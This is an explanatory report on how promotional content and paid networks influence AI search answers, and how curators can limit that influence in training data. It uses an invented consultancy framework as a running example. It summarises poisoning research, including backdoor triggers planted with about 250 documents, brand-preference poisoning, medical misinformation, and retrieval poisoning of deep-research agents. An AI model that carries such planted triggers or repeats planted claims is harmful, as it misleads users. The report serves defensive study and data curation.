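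The assistants varied widely. For one question, which the article doesn't specify, Copilot named the conference in 39% of its answers in March, 57% in April and 65% in May, while ChatGPT never named it.

The pages backfired when an assistant used them to recommend a rival. Of the answers that cited a page promoting the conference, 43% didn't mention the conference at all. A "best conferences" list has to include other conferences, and the assistants sometimes chose those. When an assistant retrieved such a page without citing it, the conference was missing from 74% of the answers. Of the answers that cited pages about the tools, only 11% didn't mention the brand. The counting method makes the tools look better in this comparison, because any appearance of "Ahrefs" counted as a mention, while the conference counted only if its full name appeared.

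Assistants cited pages inconsistently. About a quarter of the pages that an assistant cited for a question were cited for it only once. The others appeared on roughly one in three of the days between their first and last citation, although the longest unbroken run lasted 52 days. A seller who checks only on a day when a page is cited could easily overestimate how often it is cited.

Ahrefs had no unpromoted conference for comparison, so some of the new mentions may have come from ordinary publicity as the event approached. Ahrefs also sells Brand Radar, which supplied the data and was one of the promoted products. But Brand Radar measured both the conference and the tools, so its use doesn't easily explain why 82% of new mentions cited the company's own pages for the conference and only 6% did for the tools. The result is probably too optimistic for the consultant, since Ahrefs is well known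 in its field and search engines already use its website heavily.

### Lists that rank their publisher first

Many of the Ahrefs pages were self-promotional listicles, "best of" lists in which the publisher ranks its own product first. According to The Atlantic's *Your Search Results Are Getting Sloptimized* (2026), Shopify, which sells software for online shops, has published at least 60 ranked lists on its blog and put itself first in all of them. When the magazine's reporter asked ChatGPT for the best way to set up an online storefront, ChatGPT listed Shopify first.

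That answer is weak evidence that the lists worked. Shopify is one of the best-known companies in its market, and a model would probably name it even without data from its blog. A company can also have an ordinary reason to compare itself with its rivals. Figma, a design-software company with at least six such lists, told the magazine that the lists help people understand what Figma does and how it compares with other tools.

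In *Self-promotional listicles analysis*, Wells (2026) tried to measure how often AI search systems cite lists in which a company promotes its own product. Wells works for Peec AI, which sells analytics for AI search. The analysis covers 232,000 citations of 13,000 lists by six systems answering questions about software from December 2025 to February 2026. About 11% of the citations were to self-promotional lists. The rate was 10.4% for Perplexity, 10.3% for Google's AI Mode and 3.6% for ChatGPT. Wells found no sign that the systems were getting better at filtering out these lists.

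The 11% is a share of citations to lists, not of all citations, although the article sometimes describes it more broadly. It covers only software, where Wells expected a lot of self-promotion. The method compared a website's domain name with the products on its list, so it would detect a list on Shopify's blog but miss one that Shopify had paid another website to publish. The analysis also does not show whether the systems recommended the products.

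Peec and Ahrefs both benefit if companies worry about their visibility in AI answers, so their numbers call for some caution. Their advice is less self-serving than one might expect. Wells tells companies not to publish self-promotional lists because of the risk to their reputation, and Makosiewicz advises them not to rank themselves first.

### A network of 1,985 accounts

A paid network can publish the same kind of list without the client's name on the website. In *GEOHUNTER*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced one Chinese operation from the accounts that published its articles to the AI answers that cited them. They paid a GEO vendor for two articles about a fictitious company. They then searched for the names of other clients promoted by the two accounts that published those articles, found more accounts, and repeated the process.

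An account counted as part of the network if it promoted several clients, shared titles with another account, or posted about a client within a day of at least two others. These criteria identified 3,755 accounts on the video site Bilibili, Baidu's publishing platform Baijiahao, and 360kuai. The team analysed 1,985 of them and classified 466,357 of their articles as paid promotion.

Only the two articles that the team bought are definitely paid. Most of the other labels were based on titles, a text classifier and the accounts' histories. A person who checked 153 articles agreed with 89% of the labels. In a separate check of 72 accounts, 60 of the 65 that the rule accepted seemed to belong to the network. But the rule accepted five of the seven accounts that the checker considered ordinary. The totals are probably a fair guide to the scale of the operation, but the rule isn't reliable enough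 to justify accusing an individual account.

These accounts seem to have very few followers, with a median of nine on Bilibili. Many used names that suggested a news outlet or an expert, and reposted ordinary news between promotions. Nearly all the lesser-known clients sold ordinary things such as skincare, bicycles and exam preparation. Between 2024 and 2025, rankings and similar recommendation articles grew from 16% to 57% of the promotions on the main group of Bilibili accounts.

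#### How much of it the assistants cited

In October 2026, the team asked nine AI assistants ten buying questions, usually three times each. Nine of the questions concerned products or services that the network promoted. In answering those nine, the assistants cited 1,580 different pages that the team could still retrieve. The network's share of these pages depends on what counts as its work.

| Attribution | Pages that count | All nine assistants | Baidu's Wenxin | ChatGPT | DeepSeek |
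|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Pages published by a network account | 4.5% | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| Extended | Also near-copies on other sites and pages with a network byline | 7.2% | 22% | 0% | 2% |
| Broad | Also any page that names the client | 20% | 38% | 16% | 5% |

The strict figure leaves out copies on other websites, and the broad one includes genuine news and reviews. All three figures are based on questions that the team modelled on the network's own titles, so they measure its presence on the topics it targeted most. Its share across all AI answers must be far lower. The ChatGPT figures also come from older models accessed through an API, so the current app may behave differently.

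Wenxin's high figure is mostly due to Baijiahao, which supplied 27% of its citations. Baidu runs both Wenxin and Baijiahao. The other assistants usually reached the network's articles through copies elsewhere. The platform's standing gets an article into the search results, which helps explain why accounts without readers can be useful to a vendor.

One client, a bicycle brand, was promoted in 1,185 articles by 188 accounts. Many of the articles described a supposedly traditional hierarchy of "one king and four queens" among bicycle makers, with the client as king. Wenxin repeated the hierarchy in two of its three answers about road bikes, and Gemini also repeated it. Google's AI Overviews instead named an established rival as king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion.

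#### The smart wristband

China Central Television's consumer-rights programme on 15 March 2026 also featured the nonexistent smart wristband from the Beijing Youth Daily investigation. Tang and colleagues report that major assistants recommended the wristband as the best in its category within days of the paid promotion.

The wristband, unlike the Marlow Ladder, had real competitors with real reviews, so other sources don't guarantee protection. But a television programme shows the attempt that worked, and this one gives no count of failures. By contrast, Liu and colleagues found that most of the systems they tested never cited their invented keyboard.

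The network's articles changed after the broadcast. On Bilibili, rankings made up 50% of its promotional titles in December 2025 and 18% in September 2026, while titles that posed a buyer's question became more common. The bicycle campaign changed its approach in early September. Some of its new articles warned readers that rankings and AI answers were misleading, then explained the brand's "real" standing. Tang and colleagues can't tell whether the accounts were avoiding detection or the clients had started ordering different content. In either case, a filter that looked only for "top ten" titles would have caught a smaller share of the promotion over time.

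### Pages that anyone can edit

Promoters can also use websites that already appear in search results because of other people's contributions. This matters for deep-research agents, which run many searches for one question and write a long report with citations. Because they read more widely, these agents might seem less vulnerable to a single promotional page.

In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) asked five agents 176 questions on 11 topics. For the three open agents, 17% to 23% of the pages they retrieved came from sites with user-generated content, such as Reddit, YouTube, Facebook and Wikipedia. More than half of these pages came from Reddit. In finished reports, 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations were to such sites, compared with 0.4% for OpenAI's agent, which cited three such pages in 176 reports.

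Different questions about a topic also led to the same pages. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products, so more searches don't always find more sources. In a simulation that did not alter the live web, promotional text on a single frequently retrieved page could cause an invented product to appear in reports on many related questions.

These figures measure exposure, and most of what users write on Reddit isn't promotion. A thread in which 40 people describe cancelling their broadband may be the best source available. The team also chose topics where it expected agents to rely on user contributions and where manipulation could be profitable, so the shares are probably higher than for questions in general. The shares varied even among these topics. Questions about cancelling services kept leading to the same discussions, while questions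 about weight-loss supplements led to hardly any recurring ones.

### From a citation to a recommendation

Tang and colleagues also measured whether answers named the network's clients. They chose 14 lesser-known clients with long-running campaigns and asked eight assistants one buying question per client, three times each. The client appeared in 52% of the 334 answers, and a leading brand from the same category appeared in 68%. The gap isn't statistically significant when answers are grouped by question.

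The campaigns may not account for all of the 52% figure, which looks impressive for a little-known brand. Nobody knows how often the assistants would have named these clients without the campaigns, and some clients also had genuine press coverage. Being named is also a weaker outcome than being recommended, because an answer can mention a brand to criticise it.

Individual categories also differed widely from the average. Clients appeared in at least 79% of answers in five categories, including exam preparation and home storage devices, and in at most 17% in four, including cat food and air conditioners. The team checked whether the strength of the leading brand explained the difference but found no evidence that it did.

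The number of articles didn't explain the split either. Clients that had published more over the previous year were no more likely to appear, and a separate test of 40 other clients gave the same result. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, however, invented devices with more articles got more citations. The difference may be due to competition, since nobody else has written about an invented device, while the fiftieth article about a cat food competes with thousands by other people. The studies aren't directly comparable, though, because one counted citations and the other counted brand names. Struggling brands may also buy more articles, which could hide a real effect.

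The results also depend on how narrow the user's question is. In the Ahrefs test, the conference appeared in 66.4% of answers about the best SEO conferences and 15.8% of answers about the best marketing conferences. The narrow question has fewer candidates, and the conference also fits it better. Makosiewicz suggests that promotion helps most when a brand already fits the question and is just missing from assistants' answers. If so, some of the effect is harmless or even useful, because a real SEO conference belongs on a list of SEO conferences, but the claim that it is the best one is still a problem.

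Citations overstate success in both studies. Of the answers that cited at least one page naming the network's client, 41% did not name the client themselves. This is close to the 43% for the Ahrefs conference, although the studies used different assistants, questions and languages. An answer about automation readiness might cite a Marlow Ladder paper for its general advice but recommend an established framework, and a log of citations would still count this as a success for the consultant.

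Competing sources can also give assistants negative information about a client. The network had published articles defending a stock-advice client, and assistants cited at least one of them in 20% of answers about whether the client was reliable. But 19 of the 25 answers mentioned that regulators had penalised the client, which the assistants could report because someone other than the client had recorded it.

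The tenth question in the original set was which GEO vendors were good, and 21 of 25 answers named at least one vendor that the network promoted. The network's accounts had published 2,628 articles advertising GEO services since 2025. A search on that subject returns many pages from many accounts, but a large share may come from companies whose business is placing such pages, rather than from independent sources.

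## Deciding what to keep in training data

A data curator has to decide before training starts whether to keep promotional text, and people may use the resulting model for years. The operator of an AI search system has more flexibility, since they can drop a promotional page as soon as somebody notices it. A sensible first step for the curator is to estimate how much the text could affect the model.

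### A tiny share of the text, but nearly every mention

Developers measure training text in tokens, the fragments that a model reads and predicts. Three English words make roughly four tokens, so the 3.4 million words of the Crimson Hexagonal Archive come to about 4.5 million tokens. In a training set of 15 trillion tokens, its share would be:

4.5 million ÷ 15 trillion = 0.0000003, or 0.00003%

If the training set were a library of a million equally long books, the archive would fill less than a third of one. The thirteen documents on the Marlow Ladder total 60,000 words and would make up about 0.0000005% of the same set.

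This calculation could lead a curator to dismiss both too easily, because it compares the consultant's text with everything else in the set, including recipes and football reports, which teach a model nothing about the Ladder. A model learns what to write after "the Marlow Ladder is" mostly from passages that contain the name. If an origin wrote *a* of the mentions of that name and everybody else wrote *b*, the origin's share is *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*).

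Suppose the name appears 700 times in the consultant's documents and nowhere else. Those documents then account for 100% of its mentions, even if the developer doubles the rest of the training set. If "automation readiness" appears 300 times in the same documents and 150,000 times elsewhere, they account for only 0.2% of its mentions.

A model may learn nothing about the Ladder, since 700 mentions may be too few, but anything it does learn will be the consultant's version.

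### What small amounts of planted text have done

Most of the evidence comes from poisoning experiments, in which researchers deliberately add harmful or false text to training data. These researchers usually study behaviour that any developer would want to prevent, so the results don't apply directly to a glossary page.

The best-known result is that 250 planted documents can be enough to make a model produce gibberish when its input contains a trigger phrase, while writing normally otherwise. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) reported this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each planted document began with up to 1,000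 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens.

Planting 250 documents worked at every model size, but planting 100 did not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, but the effect was about equally strong, so the number of documents mattered more than their share.

This is relevant to coined terms because a trigger is also a phrase that hardly appears anywhere else, and more text on other subjects doesn't dilute it. But producing gibberish is easy to learn, because every planted document contained the same switch from sense to nonsense and the model didn't have to remember any facts. The 250 figure is therefore not an estimate of how many pages would establish the Marlow Ladder. A set of facts might take more, or fewer if each page repeats the name dozens of times. Souly and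 colleagues also tested another trigger that made a model switch from English to German, and found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

#### Product preferences

An earlier experiment was closer to advertising. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were planted. The planted text consisted of short dialogues, with no trigger, that always favoured one product over another, such as HP printers over Epson printers, or always gave the same wrong answer to a factual comparison. After further training as chatbots, the models still favoured the planted choices more often than models trained without the planted text.

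However, 0.1% of a 15-trillion-token training set is 15 billion tokens, more than 3,000 times the size of the Crimson Hexagonal Archive. The team tried smaller shares only for a gibberish trigger.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tested smaller shares for brand preferences. They used three pairs of rivals: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 short exchanges that favoured one side, planted 40 and kept 20 for testing. The score was how often a model considered a statement in favour of the promoted company more likely than the same statement with the names swapped. These are the results for their largest model, which had 1.3 billion parameters:

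| Planted share of training text | After pretraining | After tuning as an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.01% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

The smallest dose moved the model by 11 points, but only about two points remained after tuning, and a dose 100 times larger left about three. The smallest model kept much more of the effect, around 40% at the highest dose. The team also tested planted text that didn't label the question and answer, so it looked more like ordinary prose. In the largest model, no measurable effect from this text remained after tuning, even at the highest dose.

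This is fairly reassuring for established products, since decades of writing by other people can offset a car maker's promotional pages. It is weaker evidence about the Marlow Ladder, because Graf and colleagues didn't test an invented name, and nobody else has written about the Ladder to offset its promotional text.

#### Medical misinformation

False claims can also affect what a model says about a subject with plenty of good sources. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Nature Medicine, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues replaced 0.001% of the tokens in the Pile, a public dataset, with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely than clean models to make harmful medical statements, but did as well on standard benchmarks.

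Planting 2,000 articles about vaccines, or one million tokens out of 100 billion, increased harmful content by 4.8%, according to a paper quoted in Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*. That increase is worrying in a medical tool, but the headline's claim that "the whole thing becomes compromised" seems exaggerated, since most of what the model wrote was presumably no worse than before. The models had at most 4 billion parameters, and the researchers judged how they completed phrases such as "side effects of", followed by the name of a vaccine. They didn't test a finished chatbot's replies to patients.

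A promoter who makes false health claims could do similar harm. The study has little bearing on true promotional text, but its benchmark result matters for any corpus, because a curator can't rely on a general test to show what a model has learned from a small group of documents.

#### Comparing the amounts

| Planted or promotional text | Tokens | Share of training text |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish trigger, Souly and colleagues | 420,000 | 0.00016% to 0.0035% |
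| Brand preferences, smallest dose in the largest model, Graf and colleagues | 520,000 | 0.001% |
| Vaccine misinformation, Alber and colleagues | 1 million | 0.001% |
| Crimson Hexagonal Archive in a set of 15 trillion | 4.5 million | 0.00003% |
| Product and factual preferences, Zhang and colleagues | 100 million | 0.1% |

The archive has the smallest share in the table but the second-largest number of tokens. The brand experiment gives some reason to think that the number of tokens matters as well as the share. Its smallest dose was 0.001% for every model, but larger models trained on more text, so the dose was about 26,000 tokens for the smallest model and 520,000 for the largest. Before tuning, the effect was 3 points in the smallest model and 11 in the largest, though the larger model may have learned more from each page. The archive's tokens are also spread over poems, essays and more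 than 40 coined terms, so far fewer are about any one term.

#### Implanted beliefs

Other experiments add false beliefs to a finished model. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, had a language model write documents that treated a false statement as true, then trained Llama 3.3 70B on them. They did this for 24 statements, ranging from plausible (Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025) to absurd (gravity follows an inverse cube law).

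The models typically adopted the false beliefs after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. With 40,000 documents, they defended most of the plausible statements when another model argued against them, and used those statements in related tasks, but their belief in the absurd ones was more fragile. Belief in the Marlow Ladder would be relatively easy to instill, since it contradicts nothing a model already knows.

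But these figures don't show how many web pages would be enough. In each run, half of the documents were about a single statement, and the model trained on them last, so no later training could weaken their effect. In pretraining, the consultant's pages would be scattered among billions of others, and the model would be tuned afterward.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) compares models that had each trained on 10,000 documents about one false fact with models that received such facts in the prompt. The models trained on the documents held on to the fact better when a user argued with them, even though the researchers had trained the other models to accept facts from a prompt. A retrieved web page also reaches a model as text in its prompt, so a user may find it harder to correct a claim from training data than one from a search result.

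#### Knowing a brand and recommending it

A model that can name a product may still recommend another. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, asked 102 models about 42 categories of products and services. When asked to name a running shoe brand, the models usually named Nike, but when asked to recommend one and then pick, they usually picked Brooks. The most common pick differed from the most commonly named brand in 26 of the 42 categories.

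Parikh then examined three open models at each stage of training. After pretraining, the models already associated some brands with recommendations. One model usually completed "If you want a good web browser, I recommend" with Firefox, but was more likely to name Chrome after "A well-known web browser is". The biggest change came later, in preference training, when a model learns which of two answers is better. This raised the share of the brand that models tend to pick by 11 to 24 points. The preference data had almost nothing to do with brands. In one set of 260,000 pairs of answers, Parikh's search found only three preferred answers naming one of these brands. Parikh suspects, but doesn't know, that the models that judged the answers passed on their own biases.

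Pretraining data influences which names a model knows and what it associates with them, but a later training stage can change which one it recommends. This limits what promoters can achieve by adding pages and what curators can achieve by removing them. The three models came from one laboratory and share much of their training method, so other developers' models may learn their preferences differently. Web search doesn't always help, because a model may not use it. In a spot check, Parikh gave Claude Opus 5.5 web search for all 42 questions, and it answered every one from memory.

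### Why rewording can work better than copying

A model trained on the same paragraph about the Ladder 50 times can get better at predicting it by memorising the order of the words. Memorising one of 50 differently worded pages doesn't help much with the other 49, so it helps more to learn what the pages have in common, such as the fact that the Ladder has five steps.

Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents teaching a false fact at 40,000 and changed how varied they were. At one extreme, every document paraphrased the same description. The paraphrases did about as well as the varied documents when the team asked about the fact directly, but variety helped a lot with questions that depended on the fact only indirectly. For instance, the team taught a model that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, then asked it to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly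 ovens wear out.

Eleven papers that paraphrase each other might teach a model to answer "What is the Marlow Ladder?" as well as eleven varied ones would. Variety would matter more for getting the model to use the Ladder in a general conversation about automation.

Removing duplicates also removes most of the benefit of exact copies. A commenter in the forum thread *where should one post to get into the training data* makes this point about the Pile. This may explain much of the advantage of rewording. When Slocum and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on a smaller set of documents, without removing the repeats, it learned the plausible facts about as well as from a larger set.

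They also found that making the documents consistent with each other and clear about the claim mattered more than making them look realistic. This gives a self-promotional corpus an advantage over a real debate, because one author can easily describe the same five steps in every document, while independent researchers would probably disagree about how many steps there should be.

*Layer of Truth* (2025) compares the effect of repeated misinformation in training data to the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to believe statements they have heard before. In a model, the repetition effect is the tendency to favour a claim because it appears more often, even when the copies share one origin. A curator who wants to limit it has to identify documents that share an origin, which the usual filters don't do.

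### Taking one corpus through the curator's choices

Suppose the consultant keeps writing for three years. A crawler then finds 590 of the consultant's pages about the Marlow Ladder and ten by others, including a critic and two firms that tried it. The pages average 900 words, or 1,200 tokens. The rates in this table are invented, except the repetition rate for the best pages, which follows the example from Olmo 3.

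| After this step | Consultant's pages | Other people's pages | Other people's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawling | 590 | 10 | 1.7% |
| Quality filter | 474 | 6 | 1.3% |
| Removal of near copies | 294 | 6 | 2.0% |
| Using 40 top-scoring pages seven times | 534 | 6 | 1.1% |
| Alternative: at most 20 pages per origin, used once | 20 | 6 | 23% |

#### Quality scores

A quality classifier may give higher scores to polished academic writing if the developer's examples of good text are Wikipedia articles or educational pages. In the example, 80% of the consultant's pages pass but only 60% of the other ten do, because the critic and one of the firms wrote informal blog posts.

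Existing filters aren't designed to catch promotion or falsehood. Graf and colleagues ran web pages with simulated comments through the filters for Olmo 3's training data. A page with a comment stating that gravity doesn't exist in Australia easily passed the quality filter. That filter scores the whole page, and the comment was only a small part of it. Overall, the filters removed most pages, keeping 5.5% of those with planted comments and 7.2% of those with their original comments. Rewriting the planted comments over several rounds, with feedback from the filters, didn't significantly improve their survival.

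The same study found that ordinary advertisements hardly ever reach training data. The team examined more than a million advertising slots in pages from Common Crawl and found no text advertisements, because a separate program inserts them after the page loads. The test did not cover articles that a site's owner publishes as sponsored content. Crawling therefore misses most of the advertising that a reader would recognise, but keeps promotional articles that look like any other page.

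A curator could instead choose sources by how carefully people check them. The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* sorts the parts of the Pile this way. It calls arXiv, PubMed and Wikipedia "stable" because people moderate them, and calls Common Crawl, GitHub and StackExchange "vulnerable". The distinction is a reasonable starting point, but it is too coarse for the Marlow Ladder. According to the supplement, arXiv screens for offensive language, non-scientific content and plagiarism. Eleven papers by one author about the same scale could pass all three checks.

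High scores can also undo part of the next step. If 40 of the consultant's 294 distinct pages score high enough to be used seven times each, and the rest are used once, the model trains on 534 pages. That comes to about 640,000 tokens, more than the smallest dose in the brand experiment.

#### Near copies and rewritten text

In the example, removing near copies deletes 180 of the consultant's pages, mostly the same papers on other websites. The remaining 294 stay because they use different words.

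The curator could use a program that compares meaning instead of wording. But if two laboratories independently measure the same thing and get the same result, their papers will also have similar meanings, and that is the most valuable kind of repetition in a training set. The program would need authorship data to determine whether the second paper was redundant.

Some developers instead create more versions of web pages by having a language model rewrite them in cleaner prose. This improves the average quality of the text, but it also improves the promotion. Graf and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to paraphrase pages in the style of Wikipedia. Claims that one company or product was better than another survived in 65% of the documents, while random characters survived in about 1%. The surviving claims read like an encyclopedia, so a curator who filters after this step loses some of the clues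 in the original style.

#### Grouping by origin

The curator can group pages by the party behind them and limit how much each group contributes. Shared accounts, author identifiers, bylines and website owners are the obvious clues. Grouping is much harder when a network hides its connections than when an archive lists its own pen names.

A cap on pages from one origin should apply only to pages about the same term or claim, and it has to count restatements. Capping everything from an origin would reduce a newspaper or a medical journal to a few articles. Capping all its pages about one term would discard most of a software manual that has 500 pages about one product, each explaining a different function. Finding restatements requires comparing the pages' content, which takes a lot of work, but the curator only needs to do it when one origin supplies nearly all the mentions of a term and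 has written dozens of pages about it.

In the example, a cap of 20 pages reduces the consultant's text to 24,000 tokens and raises other people's share of the pages from 1.1% to 23%. The curator should include the earliest full description of the Ladder in the 20, along with any paper that has data about real companies. The cap should also exclude these pages from repetition, because the quality score would otherwise multiply them again.

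A fixed limit on documents from each origin is better for small projects than a sliding scale. If the curator weighted each origin by the square root of its number of pages, the consultant's 294 pages would count as about 17, but the flood laboratory's two preprints and dataset on "return debt" would count as 1.7 documents instead of three. With a limit of 20, all three would count in full.

The experiments above didn't test such a cap, so the right limit is a guess. Graf and colleagues suggest related measures, such as giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account and checking for text added to a page between crawls. These measures would be better at catching planted comments than at catching the consultant's pages, since the consultant owns the website.

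Grouping can also catch innocent authors, as it seems to have done in the study of the Chinese promotional network. Such mistakes matter less when the penalty is a cap rather than deletion, because the wrongly grouped pages still contribute something.

#### Labels for sources

A curator can also keep the text and label it with its source. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) proposes putting each page's web address in front of its text, then leaving the addresses out near the end of training so that the model can work without them. This sped up pretraining by up to 33%. Adding a suitable address to a prompt could also improve the finished model's results and reduce harmful output, which suggests that the model had learned to associate different sources with different kinds of text.

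The hope is that the model would learn what the consultant's site says about the Marlow Ladder without treating it as common knowledge. The study doesn't test this, or whether the effect of the addresses lasts after the model is trained as an assistant.

The label also has to be fairly specific. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that web addresses and detailed quality scores sped up learning when they came before the text, while coarse categories did not. Combining an address with a detailed score helped early in training but made no difference by the end. A label that says only "self-published" might therefore be too vague to speed up learning, although it could still be useful for attribution. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages and found that labels could also make a model worse at inferring a text's hidden properties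 from a short passage, which may matter for chatbots because the questions they receive are often short.

It is less clear whether models learn more from sources that seem reliable. Slocum and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Krasheninnikov and colleagues that suggests they may. But when Slocum and colleagues rewrote their own documents so that the people and institutions in them were well known, invented or absent, it made no difference to what the model believed. Replacing technical language with everyday words did reduce belief on some tests. If these results also hold in pretraining, a famous university's name on a Marlow Ladder paper would affect a model's beliefs less than the paper's technical vocabulary would.

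But those were clues inside individual documents, while a curator can apply a label consistently across a whole training set. Slocum and colleagues similarly put a tag before each synthetic document and mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without these two measures, the model mentioned the false fact too often in answers to unrelated questions. A curator would want to prevent such mentions, though the researchers don't say in the main account how much of the benefit came from the tag.

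#### Questions before and after training

The curator can check these choices by training small models with and without the corpus and asking them the same questions. Training a large model twice to check one consultant's corpus would be too expensive. A cheaper method is to continue training from a saved copy of a partly trained model, as Souly and colleagues did in their language-switching experiment.

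The questions should separate knowledge of the Ladder from belief in it:

- What is the Marlow Ladder, and who proposed it?
- Do many companies use the Marlow Ladder?
- How can a company tell whether it is ready for automation?
- What is the Harlow Ladder? (This one doesn't exist, so a confident answer reveals guessing.)

The comparison with a clean model matters because models favour some companies even without planted text. In the brand experiment, the largest tuned model favoured the promoted companies 54.0% of the time at the highest dose, only 2.7 percentage points more than the clean model's 51.3%.

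Suppose the curator asks both models each question 100 times. The model trained on the uncapped corpus describes the Ladder correctly 70 times, calls it widely used 45 times, and mentions it 6 times when asked the general question about automation. With the cap, the figures are 50, 8 and 0. The cap has made the model somewhat worse at explaining the Ladder and much less likely to exaggerate its popularity. Most curators would probably accept that. If the figures with the cap had been 5, 3 and 0, they might try a higher limit, because a model that hasn't learned about the Ladder can't answer a user who asks who proposed it.

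The test should also cover the model after tuning, when much of the effect may have disappeared. Results from small models can be misleading, because small models kept more of the planted preferences after tuning than larger ones did. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers put harmless test patterns into large training runs at several doses, then check which ones survive. Curators now have little evidence about real models, and this would provide some.

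### The cost to new and minority ideas

A strict rule against ideas with only one origin would mostly harm honest authors. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 people or groups each coined a term last year, 900 for ordinary research and 100 mainly for promotion. A curator who drops every term without an independent source might remove 95 of the promotional terms and 850 of the others. A cap of 20 pages per term might affect 60 of the promotional terms and 15 of the others, and it wouldn't remove any term entirely. A model trained under the stricter rule would miss "return debt" in the years when chatbot users have few other ways to hear of it.

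Quality filters can also exclude valuable writing. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier researchers who warned that rule-based filters can erase the experiences of marginalised people. A classifier that scores polished explanations highly would probably give lower scores to an oral history, or to a good paper by somebody writing in a third language. Unlike the consultant, other people with something to say often can't afford an editor.

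Languages with little text online are the hardest case. Graf and colleagues warn that the web may be easier to saturate in such a language, which is a reason for curators to be stricter. But suppose only 40 pages in a language discuss a local land dispute, and one small newspaper wrote 30 of them. A cap of 20 would remove a quarter of everything available on the subject. Somebody who reads the language has to judge whether those articles report different events. If they do, they aren't restatements, and the cap shouldn't apply.

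Mistakes can also carry over into later training sets. A curator can limit the damage by publishing a list of the documents that a cap excluded, with the reason and a review date. If three other companies have tested the Marlow Ladder by then, the next training set can include their reports and more of the consultant's papers.

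## How models weigh sources now

Some of the consultant's pages will get past any curator or search filter, and a model then has to weigh them. People have to do the same with what others tell them, and most of the concepts used in tests on models come from research on people.

### How people judge a source

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale history students identical articles with different names at the end. One article discussed whether anyone could build a practicable atomic submarine. Some students saw it under the name of the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the class had rated trustworthy, and others under that of the Soviet newspaper Pravda, which 1% had rated trustworthy. Each student read four articles and filled in questionnaires five days before reading them, immediately afterwards and four weeks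 later. The main results come from the 61 students who were present all three times.

Immediately after reading, a net 23.0% of the students' opinions had moved towards the article's position when the source was trusted, compared with 6.6% when it wasn't. The source made much less difference to what they learned, with 84% and 81.5% of answers correct on a quiz about the facts.

Four weeks later, the net shift was 12.3% for trusted sources and 14.0% for distrusted ones, so the advantage had disappeared. Hovland and Weiss suggest that people stop connecting a claim with its source sooner than they forget the claim, which psychologists call the sleeper effect. Someone who hears from a chatbot that the Marlow Ladder is one consultant's proposal may therefore remember the five steps longer than the caveat, though students in a lecture hall are only a rough guide to chatbot users.

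Later researchers divided credibility into parts. Tseng and Fogg (1999), in *Credibility and Computing Technology*, describe it as something people perceive in a source, based on its apparent trustworthiness and expertise. They distinguish four kinds:

- Presumed credibility comes from general assumptions, such as the stereotype that car salespeople shade the truth.
- Reputed credibility comes from what third parties report, including awards, titles and links from other websites.
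- Surface credibility comes from simple inspection, such as the look of a page.
- Experienced credibility comes from first-hand use over time.

The eleven Marlow Ladder papers have surface credibility because of their layout. They also link to one another, which gives them some reputed credibility with anyone who mistakes those links for endorsements. The scale can gain experienced credibility only from companies that try it.

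Tseng and Fogg also name two opposite mistakes. A gullibility error is believing a source that isn't credible, and an incredulity error is rejecting one that is useful. They observed that schools and other institutions taught people to avoid gullibility, but no outside group was trying to reduce incredulity. A chatbot that dismissed every self-published term would make an incredulity error by rejecting the flood laboratory's "return debt".

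The consultant's praise for the Ladder is weak evidence, because the consultant benefits when companies adopt it and would probably have praised it whether or not it worked. The consultant may well know more about automation than most readers, but *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) argues that the major problem with relying on other people is their interests and honesty, not their competence. Other people are wrong about as often as we are, and they know things we don't, but their interests rarely match ours exactly. The paper calls the habit of checking for such problems epistemic vigilance and treats it as the opposite of blind trust. It compares the habit to walking down a crowded street, where people trust each other while watching for anyone careless.

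In *Lateral Reading* (Wineburg and McGrew, 2017), 10 historians, 10 professional fact checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluated live websites. The historians and students were often misled by features that a website's owner can easily manipulate. According to MiddleWeb's *Teach Students to Read Like Fact Checkers Do*, many historians relied on fonts and footnotes, and some misjudged which of two organisations was more reputable. The fact checkers read laterally, leaving the page and opening new tabs to find out what others said about it.

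Leaving the page isn't always enough. Stanford News (2017) reports that some historians and students left but then clicked indiscriminately on high-ranking results, without understanding how search optimisation affects the order. A search for the Marlow Ladder returns only the consultant's pages, so it might be more useful to look up the consultant, which could turn up a price list for Ladder assessments.

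### Which source wins a disagreement

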